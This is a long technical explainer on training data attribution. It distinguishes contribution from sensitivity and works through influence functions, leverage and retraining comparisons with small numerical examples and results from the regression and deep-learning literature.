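# Contribution and sensitivity: two questions about how a trained model depends on a training example

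## Two questions about one training example

Training data attribution scores each example in a model's training data by its importance to some output of the model. The examples might be labelled photographs, rows of a spreadsheet or web pages. The output might be one prediction, or the size of the model's error on one test question. People use these scores to look for mislabelled data, trace the source of odd behaviour and choose what to train on next.

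The "importance" of a training example can mean at least two things. One is how different the model's output would be if the developer had trained it without the example. The other is how different the output would be if somebody trained the current model a little further without the example, compared with training it further on all the data. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, call the first contribution and the second sensitivity. The two can differ completely, even for a model with two parameters and two training examples.

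### What happens in a training run

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means finding good values for them. The Greek letter θ (theta) stands for the whole list of parameters, whether there are two or many billions.

To tell good parameter values from bad ones, the developer needs a measure of error, called the loss. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines it as a measure of how far a model's prediction is from its label, which is the right answer that comes with the example. Adding up the losses on all the training examples gives a single number for each setting of the parameters. You can picture this as a landscape where the parameters are your position and the total loss is the height of the ground.

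The gradient is the slope of that landscape. It has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. The Hessian is the curvature, a square table of numbers that records how the gradient changes from place to place. *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes* (2019) treats these two objects as the basic description of the landscape's local shape. Curvature matters for what follows because ground that curves upward in every direction forms a bowl with one lowest point, whereas ground with no curvature in some direction can form a valley whose floor is level, with many equally low points.

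Gradient descent is the standard way to reduce the loss. The algorithm computes the gradient of the loss at the current parameters, multiplies it by a small number called the learning rate, subtracts the result from the parameters, and repeats. According to *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), almost all training in deep learning uses small variants of this procedure.

During a long run, developers usually save checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters at particular moments. A checkpoint is not a complete record of training. *Training checkpoints*, a guide for the widely used software library TensorFlow, states that the file contains the exact parameter values but no description of the computation that uses them.

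The last ingredient is the evaluation function g(z, θ), the number whose change we want to explain. Here z is a test case and θ is the parameters of whichever model we are examining. Wei and colleagues note that g is commonly the loss or the model's output on z, and that it can also be a sum over several test cases.

### Contribution and sensitivity as formulas

Let D be the training data and D₋ᵢ the same data with example i taken out. Let A be the training algorithm. Wei and colleagues treat A as a function that takes a dataset and some initial parameters θ₀ and returns the final parameters:

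θf = A(D, θ₀)

The initial parameters may be random numbers, or they may come from a model that somebody has already trained on other data. With this notation, the contribution of example i to the output on z is

contribution = g(z, A(D, θ₀)) − g(z, A(D₋ᵢ, θ₀))

The left-hand term is the output of the actual trained model. The right-hand term requires a second training run from the same initial parameters, with the example removed and the procedure otherwise unchanged. Researchers call this leave-one-out retraining. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes the change in test loss after retraining without one or more examples as a natural "ground-truth" for attribution.

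For sensitivity, both runs begin at the finished model:

sensitivity = g(z, A′(D, θf)) − g(z, A′(D₋ᵢ, θf))

A′ is the procedure for further training. The investigator must be able to run it, but it need not be the developer's original algorithm. Wei and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their scores have the opposite sign. They also average over the random order of examples during further training.

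The formula compares two further-trained models because developers often stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point. More training then changes the output whatever data is used, and researchers can subtract that change using the run on the full dataset. Comparing one further-trained model with the finished model would be simpler, but the result would include that change.

If A′ is the same as A, the formulas differ only in that contribution has θ₀ where sensitivity has θf. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the difference between a cold start, which retrains from the initial parameters, and a warm start, which retrains from the parameters that training has already reached.

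Someone who wants to know where an ability came from is asking about contribution. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, observe that data which helped to form an ability may add little once the model has learned from it. Such data could have a large contribution even though training on it again would now have almost no effect. Sensitivity is the more natural question when the finished model is what matters, because somebody is about to deploy it or train it further, or because nobody can repeat the original run. Wei and colleagues call sensitivity a "localized" notion of contribution.

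Many practical concerns can be phrased as either question. *The Memory Perturbation Equation* (Nickl, Xu and colleagues, 2023) lists three: errors and biases in the data, dependence on private information, and vulnerability to malicious manipulation. In the case of manipulation, one can ask whether a planted record caused a behaviour, or whether the behaviour would fade if training continued without the record.

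Researchers don't use these terms consistently, which makes the literature harder to read. Nickl and colleagues use "sensitivity" for the deviation caused by removing examples and retraining, including deviation throughout training, which is contribution in the terms used here. To tell which quantity a paper means by "sensitivity", readers need to check where its counterfactual run begins.

### Two examples, two parameters

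Take a model with parameters u and v that predicts u·x1 + v·x2 for an input (x1, x2). It has two training examples:

- Example A has input (1, 1) and label 2.
- Example B has input (1, −1) and label 0.

(Example A has nothing to do with the algorithm A.) The loss on each example is half the squared error, so the total loss is

½(u + v − 2)² + ½(u − v)²

Training starts at (0, 0) and uses gradient descent. The evaluation function is the model's prediction for the test point (1, 0), which is u.

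The gradient of the total loss is (2u − 2, 2v − 2), which equals (−2, −2) at the start. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves the parameters to (0.2, 0.2) and the second to (0.36, 0.36). They keep rising together to (1, 1), where the gradient is zero. The model then fits both examples perfectly and predicts 1 for the test point.

If we remove example A and retrain from (0, 0), the remaining loss is ½(u − v)², with gradient (u − v, v − u). This gradient is zero at (0, 0), so gradient descent leaves the parameters there and the prediction for the test point is 0. Example A's contribution is therefore 1 − 0 = 1, the whole of the original prediction.

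To measure sensitivity, we continue training from (1, 1). Training on both examples changes nothing because the gradient is zero. Training without example A also changes nothing, because u and v are equal and example B's gradient is therefore zero. The prediction is 1 in both cases, so the sensitivity to example A is 0.

| Training data | Starts at | Ends at | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
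| Both examples | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Example B only | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Both examples | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Example B only | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |

The gap between 1 and 0 comes from the shape of the loss, not from approximation, since both calculations are exact. With both examples present, the Hessian has 2 in each diagonal entry and 0 elsewhere. The loss curves upward in every direction, and (1, 1) is its only minimum. Without example A, the Hessian has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the curvature along the line u = v is zero. Every point on that line now minimizes the loss, so example B gives no reason to prefer (1, 1) to (0, 0).

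The point a run reaches on the valley floor depends on where the run starts. Bae and colleagues cite the general result that, for quadratic losses like this one, gradient descent ends at the minimum closest to its starting point. Suppose the developer had started at (3, 1). Training on both examples would still have ended at (1, 1), but retraining without example A would have ended at (2, 2), the nearest point on the valley floor, with a prediction of 2. Example A's contribution would then have been 1 − 2 = −1. The finished model would be the same and the sensitivity would still be 0, but the contribution would have the opposite sign.

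Retraining from (0, 0) without example B still leads to (1, 1), because example A alone moves the parameters up the diagonal. Example B's contribution and the model's sensitivity to it are both 0. Example A therefore ranks above example B by contribution, but the two tie by sensitivity.

Sensitivity can be nonzero, and it can be larger than the contribution. Suppose the developer had stopped after one step, at (0.2, 0.2), where the prediction is 0.2. Retraining for one step without example A gives a prediction of 0, so the contribution to this half-trained model is 0.2. One further step on both examples raises the prediction to 0.36, while one further step without example A leaves it at 0.2, so the sensitivity is 0.16. If further training continues until the parameters settle, the prediction is 1 with example A and 0.2 without it, so the sensitivity is 0.8. A sensitivity score therefore means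 little unless the amount of further training is stated.

The value at (1, 1) is zero because the model fits the example perfectly. Once the loss on an example reaches its minimum, the example's gradient is zero, so leaving it out of the next step makes no difference. A reviewer of Wei and colleagues' paper raised a version of this problem, and they acknowledge that sensitivity may be hard to measure once a model has saturated on an example.

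### How much of the example to take away

A developer could also keep the example and change its weight, the factor that multiplies its loss in the total. Bae and colleagues write this as subtracting ε times the example's loss from the average loss over N examples. Setting ε to 1/N removes the example entirely, and smaller positive values reduce its weight. In the limit as ε approaches zero, the question is how fast the output changes as the weight begins to change, which is a derivative.

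Whether to change an example's weight slightly or remove the example entirely is a separate choice from whether to measure sensitivity or contribution. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) treats the learning algorithm as a function from a list of example weights to the parameters of the trained model, and takes derivatives with respect to those weights. The change in weight is tiny, but the counterfactual run covers the whole of training from the beginning, so the result measures contribution. Papers that call such a derivative a sensitivity are using the word in its ordinary mathematical sense, and are still describing a change to the original run.

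In the two-example model, removing example A changes the final prediction, but only reducing its weight does not. If example A has weight w, its loss is w·½(u + v − 2)². For any w above zero, however small, the lowest point is still (1, 1), because the model can fit both examples perfectly. Training from (0, 0) with w = 0.01 reaches the same point as with w = 1, but more slowly. At w = 0, the parameters never leave (0, 0). If each run starts from the initial parameters and continues until they settle, the derivative of the prediction with respect to w is 0 at w = 1, and the effect of full removal is 1.

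Matlin and colleagues point out that removing a document and reweighting it are different counterfactuals, so an estimate for one does not justify a conclusion about the other. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set out three choices required in computing a score: the behaviour to measure, the change to the training example, and the training process that follows the change. Contribution and sensitivity differ in the training process. Two people who choose the same training process can still get different scores if one deletes the example and the other reduces its weight by one per cent.

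### What the investigator has to work with

Which of these quantities someone can compute depends on what they have access to. Wei and colleagues distinguish three levels of access, all of which include the training data, and observe that what is being explained changes with the level.

An investigator who has the training algorithm can rerun it on different subsets of the data. The scores then describe how the algorithm's results depend on the examples it receives. Developers are usually in this position. In the two-example model, the investigator could rerun gradient descent without example A and see the parameters stay at (0, 0).

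An investigator who has the checkpoints and details such as the learning rates, but can't rerun the algorithm, can still follow the path that training took. The scores then describe that trajectory. With the checkpoints (0, 0), (0.2, 0.2) and (0.36, 0.36), the investigator could compute each example's gradient at each checkpoint and find that example B's was always zero, so all the movement came from example A. With this level of access, it also makes sense to ask about a single appearance of an example. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes earlier work on removing a data point from a single step of training, and on how the same example can have different effects at different points in a run.

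In the final-model-only setting, the investigator has only θf and the data. Wei and colleagues consider this the most widely applicable of the three settings, because anyone can download open-weight models from platforms such as Hugging Face, and the person who wants an explanation often didn't train the model. They also include cases where the algorithm exists but costs too much to run again. The scores in this setting describe the model that people will use.

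This last investigator cannot "go back in time", as Wei and colleagues put it. In the two-example model, the investigator has the parameters (1, 1) and both examples, and can run further training to obtain a sensitivity of 0, although doing the same for a real neural network takes more care. But the investigator cannot calculate example A's contribution from the file and the data. The contribution is 1 if the developer started at (0, 0) and −1 if the developer started at (3, 1), and the released file would be the same in both cases.

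## 1974 to 2016, regression, where both questions have the same answer

The statisticians who first measured the influence of single observations worked mostly on regression, which means fitting a formula with a few coefficients to a table of measurements. The usual method, least squares, chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors. If the table has many more rows than the formula has coefficients, there is normally one best choice, which a statistician can compute directly without picking a starting point. Deleting a row and refitting then gives the same coefficients as if the row had never been in the table.

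### Bad measurements and unusual rows

Statisticians cared about single observations because so many of them were wrong. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, listed common causes, such as misplaced decimal points and copying errors, and collected figures on how often errors occurred. A spot check of medical data in one clinic found gross errors in 8 to 12 per cent of values. In a set of earthquake readings, 5 per cent were certainly wrong and another 2 per cent were suspect. Hampel concluded that 5 to 10 per cent wrong values were "the rule rather than the exception", and wanted estimation methods that put a limit on the damage.

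*The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) studies what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator. Suppose we replace a small fraction ε of a population with copies of a single value x, recompute the estimate, and divide the change by ε. The limit as ε approaches zero is the influence of x. If the population has mean μ, the new mean is (1 − ε)μ + εx, so the influence of x on the mean is x − μ. This grows without bound as x moves away from the rest of the data, so one misplaced decimal point can ruin an average. The influence of x on the median is bounded, because an extreme value counts only as one more value above or below the middle.

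Hampel's curve describes an estimation method and covers every value an observation might take. Jaeckel (1972), in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a Bell Laboratories memorandum, applied a similar derivative to the observations actually in a sample. The ordinary jackknife estimates how variable an estimate is by omitting each observation in turn and recomputing the estimate. Jaeckel pointed out that omitting an observation is the same as giving it a weight of zero, and proposed giving it only slightly less weight than the others instead. Influence functions for trained models take the same approach.

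Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, went back to full deletion so that an analyst who had found a few odd-looking rows could tell which of them mattered to the result. Cook's measure, now known as Cook's distance, is the distance between the coefficients fitted with and without a row, scaled by the statistical uncertainty in the coefficients. One of Cook's test cases was a table of American employment and six economic variables for 1947 to 1962. The year that fitted worst was 1956, but deleting 1951 moved the coefficients most, to the edge of their 35 per cent confidence region.

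Cook described the measure as a way to judge the "contribution" of each data point, and one of its components as a measure of "sensitivity". Nobody had to distinguish the two terms, because a least squares fit has no training history that could make their answers differ.

Many other measures followed. In *Influential Observations, High Leverage Points, and Outliers in Linear Regression* (1986), Chatterjee and Hadi complained of a "bewilderingly large number" of them and argued that an analyst needed only three, along with some graphs.

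### Deriving the influence function

The modern formula for a trained model follows from the fact that the gradient is zero at a minimum. The derivation below is based on that of Bae and colleagues, but uses the total loss instead of the average loss, so setting ε to 1 removes the example completely.

Let J(θ) be the training objective, which is the total loss plus any penalty on the parameters, and let θ* be its minimum. Let Lᵢ(θ) be the loss on example i. Reducing the weight of example i by ε gives the down-weighted objective

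Q(θ, ε) = J(θ) − εLᵢ(θ)

For each ε, the response function r(ε) gives the parameters that minimize this objective. At ε = 0 the objective is unchanged, so r(0) = θ*. At ε = 1 the example is gone, so r(1) is the set of parameters we want to find without retraining.

Since r(ε) is a minimum, the gradient of the down-weighted objective is zero there:

∇J(r(ε)) − ε∇Lᵢ(r(ε)) = 0

This equation defines r(ε) only indirectly. The implicit function theorem lets us differentiate it anyway. If the objective is smooth and its Hessian at θ* has an inverse, the theorem guarantees that, for ε close to zero, the equation has exactly one solution near θ*, and that this solution moves smoothly as ε changes. Differentiating both terms with respect to ε gives

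[∇²J(r(ε)) − ε∇²Lᵢ(r(ε))] r′(ε) − ∇Lᵢ(r(ε)) = 0

At ε = 0 the second term in the brackets disappears. Writing H for the Hessian of J at θ*, we are left with H r′(0) = ∇Lᵢ(θ*), and so

r′(0) = H⁻¹∇Lᵢ(θ*)

This is the influence function. At the minimum, the gradients of all the examples and the penalty sum to zero. Taking some weight off example i leaves a small nonzero gradient, which the inverse Hessian converts into a change in the parameters. The change is larger in directions where the objective curves less.

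To estimate the effect of removing the example, we assume that the parameters keep moving at this initial rate all the way to ε = 1:

r(1) ≈ θ* + H⁻¹∇Lᵢ(θ*)

Multiplying by the gradient of the evaluation function g turns this into a change in the model's output. With the sign used here for contribution, the original output minus the output without the example, the estimate is

contribution ≈ −∇g(z, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇Lᵢ(θ*)

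Sign conventions vary between papers, which causes a lot of confusion. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) increases the weight of an example instead of reducing it, so its formula for the parameters has a minus sign, and removing an example from an average over n examples changes its weight by −1/n. When the output is the loss on a test case, a positive score here means that giving the example more weight would increase the test loss.

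Extending the initial rate to ε = 1 is an approximation, and it can be a bad one. This first-order estimate drops the terms in ε² and higher that appear in the full expansion in Jaeckel's memorandum.

### Why the starting point stops mattering

A function is strictly convex if the straight line joining any two points on its graph lies above the graph everywhere between them. Such a function cannot have two lowest points. Suppose two different parameter settings both gave the lowest possible value, m. The line joining their points on the graph would be level at height m, so the function's value halfway between them would be below m, which contradicts the assumption that m is the lowest value.

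Now let J₋ᵢ be the objective without example i, and suppose that J and J₋ᵢ are both strictly convex and that every training run continues until it reaches the minimum. The original run ends at θ*, the only minimum of J. Retraining without the example starts from θ₀ and ends at θ*₋ᵢ, the only minimum of J₋ᵢ. Further training without the example starts from θ* and must end at θ*₋ᵢ as well, because there is nowhere else for it to end. Further training on all the data stays at θ*. Therefore

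sensitivity = g(z, θ*) − g(z, θ*₋ᵢ) = contribution

Wei and colleagues state this result for models such as linear and logistic regression, provided that retraining and further training minimize the same objective. If an investigator's further training includes a penalty that the developer did not use, the two minima can differ and the argument fails.

The argument also needs strict convexity after the example has gone, and the two-example model lost it along with example A.

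### The two-example model with a penalty

A small change to the model repairs this. Suppose the developer adds a penalty of 0.05(u² + v²), which favours small parameters. This is a common practice called regularization. The objective is now

½(u + v − 2)² + ½(u − v)² + 0.05(u² + v²)

Its gradient is (2.1u − 2, 2.1v − 2), so the minimum is at u = v = 2/2.1, or 0.952. The prediction for the test point (1, 0) is u, so the penalty lowers it from 1 to 0.952.

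If we remove example A, the remaining objective is ½(u − v)² + 0.05(u² + v²). Neither term can be negative, and (0, 0) is the only point where both are zero, so it is the only minimum. Retraining ends there from any start, including (0, 0), (3, 1) and the finished model, so the contribution and the fully converged sensitivity are both 0.952.

Full convergence matters a lot here because, starting from the finished model, each step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 reduces u and v by just 1 per cent. Further training on all the data does not change the parameters, so the whole drop in the prediction counts as sensitivity.

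| Further steps without example A | Prediction | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.952 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.861 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.349 | 0.604 |
| 500 | 0.006 | 0.946 |
| Until convergence | 0 | 0.952 |

Stopping after ten steps would give a sensitivity less than a tenth as large as the contribution, even though the theorem applies to this model. The theorem describes where the runs end and puts no limit on how long they take. The original training from (0, 0) gets within 1 per cent of its end point in 20 steps, but removing 99 per cent of example A's effect takes 459. Removal is slower because the curvature along the line u = v is 2.1 with example A and 0.1 without it.

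The influence function is even less accurate. At the minimum, the model predicts 1.905 for example A, whose label is 2, so the gradient of its loss is (−0.095, −0.095). The Hessian of the full objective has 2.1 in each diagonal entry and 0 elsewhere, so multiplying the gradient by its inverse divides each entry by 2.1, which gives an estimated change of −0.045 in each parameter. The formula therefore predicts a drop of 0.045, about the same as the drop after five steps of further training, when the true drop is 0.952. The derivative correctly gives the rate at which the fully trained model's prediction begins to fall as example A loses weight. The error comes from assuming that this rate stays the same until the weight is zero.

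### Leverage

For linear models with squared error, a quantity called leverage corrects the estimate exactly. If an example has input x, its leverage is

h = xᵀH⁻¹x

Leverage is the rate at which the model's prediction for an example changes when we change that example's label and refit. Example A has input (1, 1), so its leverage is 2/2.1, or 0.952. (The prediction for the test point also happens to be 2/2.1 in this model.) If we raised example A's label from 2 to 3 and refit, the model's prediction for it would rise by 0.952, so that prediction depends almost entirely on example A itself.

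A small error on a high-leverage example is therefore poor evidence that the model would predict it well without training on it. The finished model misses example A's label by only 0.095, but a model trained without A predicts 0 and misses by 2. Dividing the first error by one minus the leverage gives the second (0.095/0.048 = 2, using unrounded figures). The same division corrects the influence function's estimate from 0.045 to 0.952.

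To see why this works, look at the Hessian. Removing an example with input x takes the matrix xxᵀ away from it, so the correct movement of the parameters uses the inverse of H − xxᵀ where the influence function uses the inverse of H. If m = H⁻¹x, then

(H − xxᵀ)m = x − x(xᵀm) = (1 − h)x

The inverse of the new Hessian therefore turns x into m/(1 − h). The gradient of the example's loss is a multiple of x, so the whole estimate is also scaled by 1/(1 − h). When example A is removed, the influence function divides by 2.1, the curvature with the example present, when it should divide by 0.1, the curvature without it. The ratio of the two is 21, which equals 1/(1 − h).

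Cook's 1977 paper gives this deletion formula for ordinary least squares, so the analyst doesn't have to run a new regression for every row. The formula also covers the penalized model here, because 0.05u² is the squared-error loss on an extra example with input (√0.1, 0) and label 0, and the other half of the penalty works the same way.

Leverage alone does not make an example influential. Example B has input (1, −1) and the same leverage as example A, but the model already fits it perfectly, so removing it changes nothing. Cook combined error and leverage by multiplying the squared error, measured in units of its own standard error, by h/(1 − h). To show how the two trade off, Cook described four imaginary observations with standardized errors of 1, 1.732, 3 and 5.196. Their leverages are 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The product is 9 for all four, so deleting any one of them would move the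 coefficients equally far. An analyst checking only the errors could dismiss the two largest as outliers but would not flag the other two observations.

### Changing the weight a little, or removing the example

In the penalized model, we can also calculate the prediction for any weight on example A between full inclusion and removal. If the weight is w and training runs to convergence, the prediction for the test point is 2w/(2w + 0.1).

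| Weight of example A | Actual prediction | Influence function's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.952 | 0.952 |
| 0.5 | 0.909 | 0.930 |
| 0.1 | 0.667 | 0.912 |
| 0.01 | 0.167 | 0.907 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.907 |

Halving the weight of example A has little effect, because A is the only example that pulls the parameters away from zero, and even at half weight it easily outweighs the penalty. Most of the fall happens below a weight of 0.1, where the penalty starts to dominate. The derivative at a weight of 1 reflects almost none of that fall.

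In *Assessment of Local Influence*, Cook (1986) made the same point with two imaginary observations. Deleting either one had the same effect on the fitted values, but their leverages were 0.95 and 0.01. Cook measured the effect of small changes in weight by the curvature of a graph of influence against weight. The curvature was about 0.02 for the high-leverage observation and 6.9 for the low-leverage one. By the deletion formula, cutting the high-leverage observation's weight to a tenth moves the fitted values 31 per cent as far as deleting it does. For the low-leverage observation, the figure is 90 per cent. Cook pointed out that an observation that matters under small changes in weight must also matter under deletion, but the reverse need not hold.

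Deletion is suited to cases where an analyst suspects a gross error and the row may contain no information at all, whereas a small reweighting is better if some rows may just be less reliable than the model assumes. Cook applied reweighting to counts of 45 flocks of snow geese, comparing an observer's visual estimates with aerial photographs. Cook reweighted all the flocks at once and looked for the pattern of weights that would disturb the fitted line most. The resulting curvature was 14.37, against a reference value of 2 for a simple random sample. The pattern suggested that, contrary to the model's assumption, the errors varied in size from flock to flock, which is hard to detect by deleting one flock at a time.

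With plenty of data, the choice usually makes little difference. Jaeckel found that, for many estimates, the ordinary and infinitesimal jackknives behave the same way as the sample grows. In least squares, the rows' leverages add up to the number of coefficients, so with 10 coefficients and 10,000 rows the average leverage is 0.001. For a row with that leverage, the influence function is off by 0.1%. With 10 coefficients and 12 rows, the average leverage is 0.83, and removing a row with that leverage has six times the estimated effect.

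The correction is exact only because squared error in a linear model has the same curvature everywhere. In logistic regression, which predicts probabilities, the curvature changes as the parameters move, so dividing by one minus the leverage gives an approximation. Retraining and further training are still equivalent for logistic regression, as long as the objective is strictly convex and training reaches the minimum.

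### More parameters than data

When a model has more parameters than training examples, the assumption of strict convexity fails, and a single minimum is no longer guaranteed. In a linear model, each example fixes only one combination of the parameters. With fewer examples than parameters, the parameters can always move in at least one direction without changing any prediction on the training data. The loss is flat in that direction, so the Hessian has no inverse and the influence function is undefined. The starting point then matters again, as Bae and colleagues note for neural networks.

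The original two-example model was a borderline case for this condition, because removing either example left fewer examples than parameters. Without the penalty, example A's leverage is exactly 1 and its error exactly 0, so the deletion formula gives zero divided by zero. In the 1977 paper, Cook warns that if the remaining rows cannot determine all the coefficients, the estimate without the deleted row is essentially undefined.

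A penalty restores the single minimum however many parameters there are, but training can take many steps to reach it if the penalty is weak. If the penalty in the two-example model were a hundred times smaller, example A's contribution would be 0.9995, and further training would eventually give the same answer. After a hundred steps, though, the sensitivity would be only 0.01, and the influence function would predict a drop of 0.0005.

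## 2017 to 2023, influence functions on neural networks and why they disagree with retraining

A neural network passes its input through layers, each with its own parameters and usually followed by a nonlinear function. The loss is not convex, there are often more parameters than training examples, and developers usually stop training before the gradient reaches zero. Each of these invalidates a step in the derivation of the influence function. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied the formula to a network anyway, which led to the later dispute.

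### Avoiding the full Hessian

Koh and Liang assumed that the training loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, and that the trained parameters minimize it. Even when these assumptions hold, the Hessian is hard to invert because it has a row and a column for every parameter. A model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, and inverting it takes on the order of 10¹⁸ operations.

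The method never forms the Hessian H. It only uses products of a vector with the Hessian of one example's loss, and a computer can calculate each product in about the time it takes to compute one gradient. The estimated contribution of example i is −∇g(z, θ*)ᵀH⁻¹∇Lᵢ(θ*). The method first calculates s = H⁻¹∇g(z, θ*) for the test case, then multiplies s by the gradient of each training example. The slow step, calculating s, therefore happens once per test case instead of once per training example.

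Koh and Liang gave two ways to find s. The method of conjugate gradients turns the inversion into a search for the vector t that minimizes ½tᵀHt − tᵀ∇g, but each step of the search goes through all the training data. The alternative uses the series

H⁻¹ = I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + …

where I is the identity matrix. The series works once the loss has been scaled so that every curvature lies between 0 and 1. (If H were the single number 0.5, the series would be 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which adds up to 2.) Each extra term costs one Hessian product, which Koh and Liang estimated from a single random training example. Later papers call this method LiSSA. For a logistic regression model with 55,000 training images, ten runs of 5,000 steps gave accurate results, so the method didn't even need to look at every image.

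Both methods can fail if the loss curves downwards in some direction, which can happen in a network that has not reached a minimum. In that case Koh and Liang used damping, which adds a constant λ to every diagonal entry of the Hessian. This has the same effect as a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θf‖² for moving away from the trained parameters θf.

### How Koh and Liang checked the estimates

Koh and Liang describe influence functions as approximations of leave-one-out retraining. They first checked this with a logistic regression model that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They picked a test image that the model got wrong, removed each of the 500 most influential training images in turn, and retrained the model each time. The actual changes in the test loss closely matched the estimates.

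They then trained a small convolutional network, a type of network designed for images, on a tenth of MNIST. It had 2,616 parameters and had not converged after 500,000 steps, so they used damping of 0.01. For each of the 100 most influential images, they removed the image and continued training from the finished parameters for 30,000 steps. The Pearson correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. (Pearson correlation is 1 when two sets of numbers lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.)

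This second check measured sensitivity. Koh and Liang compared each further-trained network with the finished one, although the definition of sensitivity calls for comparing it with a network trained further on all the data. For a single test image, that choice shifts all 100 measured changes by the same amount, so the correlation is unchanged.

Some of their most striking demonstrations also relied on convex models. In one, they altered a single training photograph too slightly for anyone to see, and this flipped the prediction on 335 of 591 test photographs. The model was Inception, a large image network, but they retrained only its top layer. As they point out, this amounts to logistic regression on the features that the lower layers compute, so it makes little difference there whether the model is retrained or trained further.

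### Basu and colleagues find the estimates fragile

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) made the same comparison on larger networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. Their ground truth was further training, as Wei and colleagues say. They followed Koh and Liang in starting from the trained parameters, and on most networks they continued training for 6 per cent of the original number of steps.

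The table shows the Pearson correlations for the test image with the highest loss, over its 40 most influential training images. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Weight decay is a penalty on large parameters, like the one in the penalized two-example model.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
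| Small convolutional network | 0.95 | 0.41 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| VGG14 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| ResNet18 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| ResNet50 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.32 |

The top-left figure agrees with Koh and Liang's result for a network of almost the same size. On MNIST, the estimates are much worse for the deeper networks. Basu and colleagues concluded that depth hurts the estimates and that weight decay is important for some architectures and datasets, but on CIFAR-10 the estimates for three of the five networks were better without weight decay. Each figure also comes from only one test image, and on the small network, rank correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images.

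The correlations also fell sharply when Basu and colleagues tested images at the 30th percentile of influence instead of the most influential ones. Removing one of these lower-ranked images has so little effect that small errors and random variation can easily hide it.

They had the same problem at a much larger scale with ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs. For two test images, the correlations were below 0.15. To find out why, they trained the finished network for two more passes through all the data without removing anything. The loss on one test image fell by 0.679, and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. They suggested that such shifts could obscure the effect of removing one photograph. A shift common to every run would not affect a correlation, but they also found that the measured effects of removal varied widely.

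The gap between contribution and sensitivity can't directly explain these failures, because the ground truth was already a form of sensitivity. Basu and colleagues also compared the two kinds of ground truth, and found that retraining from scratch gave correlations and parameters similar to those from further training. The formula also predicted the effects of further training poorly, at least over the number of steps they used. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) still described the reason for the fragility as unclear and re-examined the earlier experiments.

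### Five sources of disagreement

Bae and colleagues split the disagreement into five parts. They started with leave-one-out retraining and changed one thing at a time until they reached the number an influence function program produces.

They first changed the starting point from the initial parameters to the finished ones, and the difference this makes is the warm-start gap. In the two-example model, the prediction was 0 after retraining without example A, but 1 after further training without it.

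The damping penalty creates the proximity gap because it holds the parameters near the finished model. The damping sometimes has to be large to offset negative curvature. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) describes a ResNet whose most negative curvature was about −5, while the regularization was about 0.0001. Bae and colleagues mostly avoided negative curvature by using the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which ignores the curvature of the network's outputs as functions of the parameters. With common losses, this matrix never has negative curvature, so a little damping is enough to make it invertible.

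The non-convergence gap arises because the developer stopped training early, so part of the change during further training comes only from training longer. Bae and colleagues regard that part as a nuisance and removed it by replacing the training loss with a similar objective that the finished parameters already minimize.

The remaining disagreement with retraining comes from two approximations. The influence function is a linear approximation of a nonlinear response, which produces linearization error. The solver also only approximates the inverse-Hessian-vector product, which produces solver error.

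Each of the first three parts is a difference between the solutions of two different problems, and it would remain even if both were solved exactly. A faster computer would not close the warm-start gap for someone who wants to know what would have happened in the original training run. Linearization and solver error are ordinary errors, differences between an approximate answer and the exact answer to the same problem.

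### The proximal Bregman response function

The problem that remains after the first three changes defines the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. For N training examples, with example k down-weighted by ε, the PBRF is the θ that minimizes

(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θf, xᵢ)) − εL(f(θ, xₖ), tₖ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θf‖²

Here f(θ, x) is the network's output for input x, and tₖ is the label of example k.

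The first term measures how far the network's outputs on the training data have moved from those of the finished model. D is a Bregman divergence, which is the loss at the new output minus the straight-line approximation to the loss at the old output:

D(y, yf) = L(y, t) − L(yf, t) − ∇L(yf, t)ᵀ(y − yf)

For half the squared error, this simplifies to ½(y − yf)², which does not depend on the label. For squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, Bae and colleagues describe the first term as a training loss whose labels are the finished model's predictions. The finished model fits those labels perfectly, so it minimizes this term even if training stopped early.

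The second term reduces the weight on example k. It has a minus sign, so minimizing it increases the loss on that example. At ε = 1/N, it removes as much weight as the example had in the original average loss. The third term is the damping penalty.

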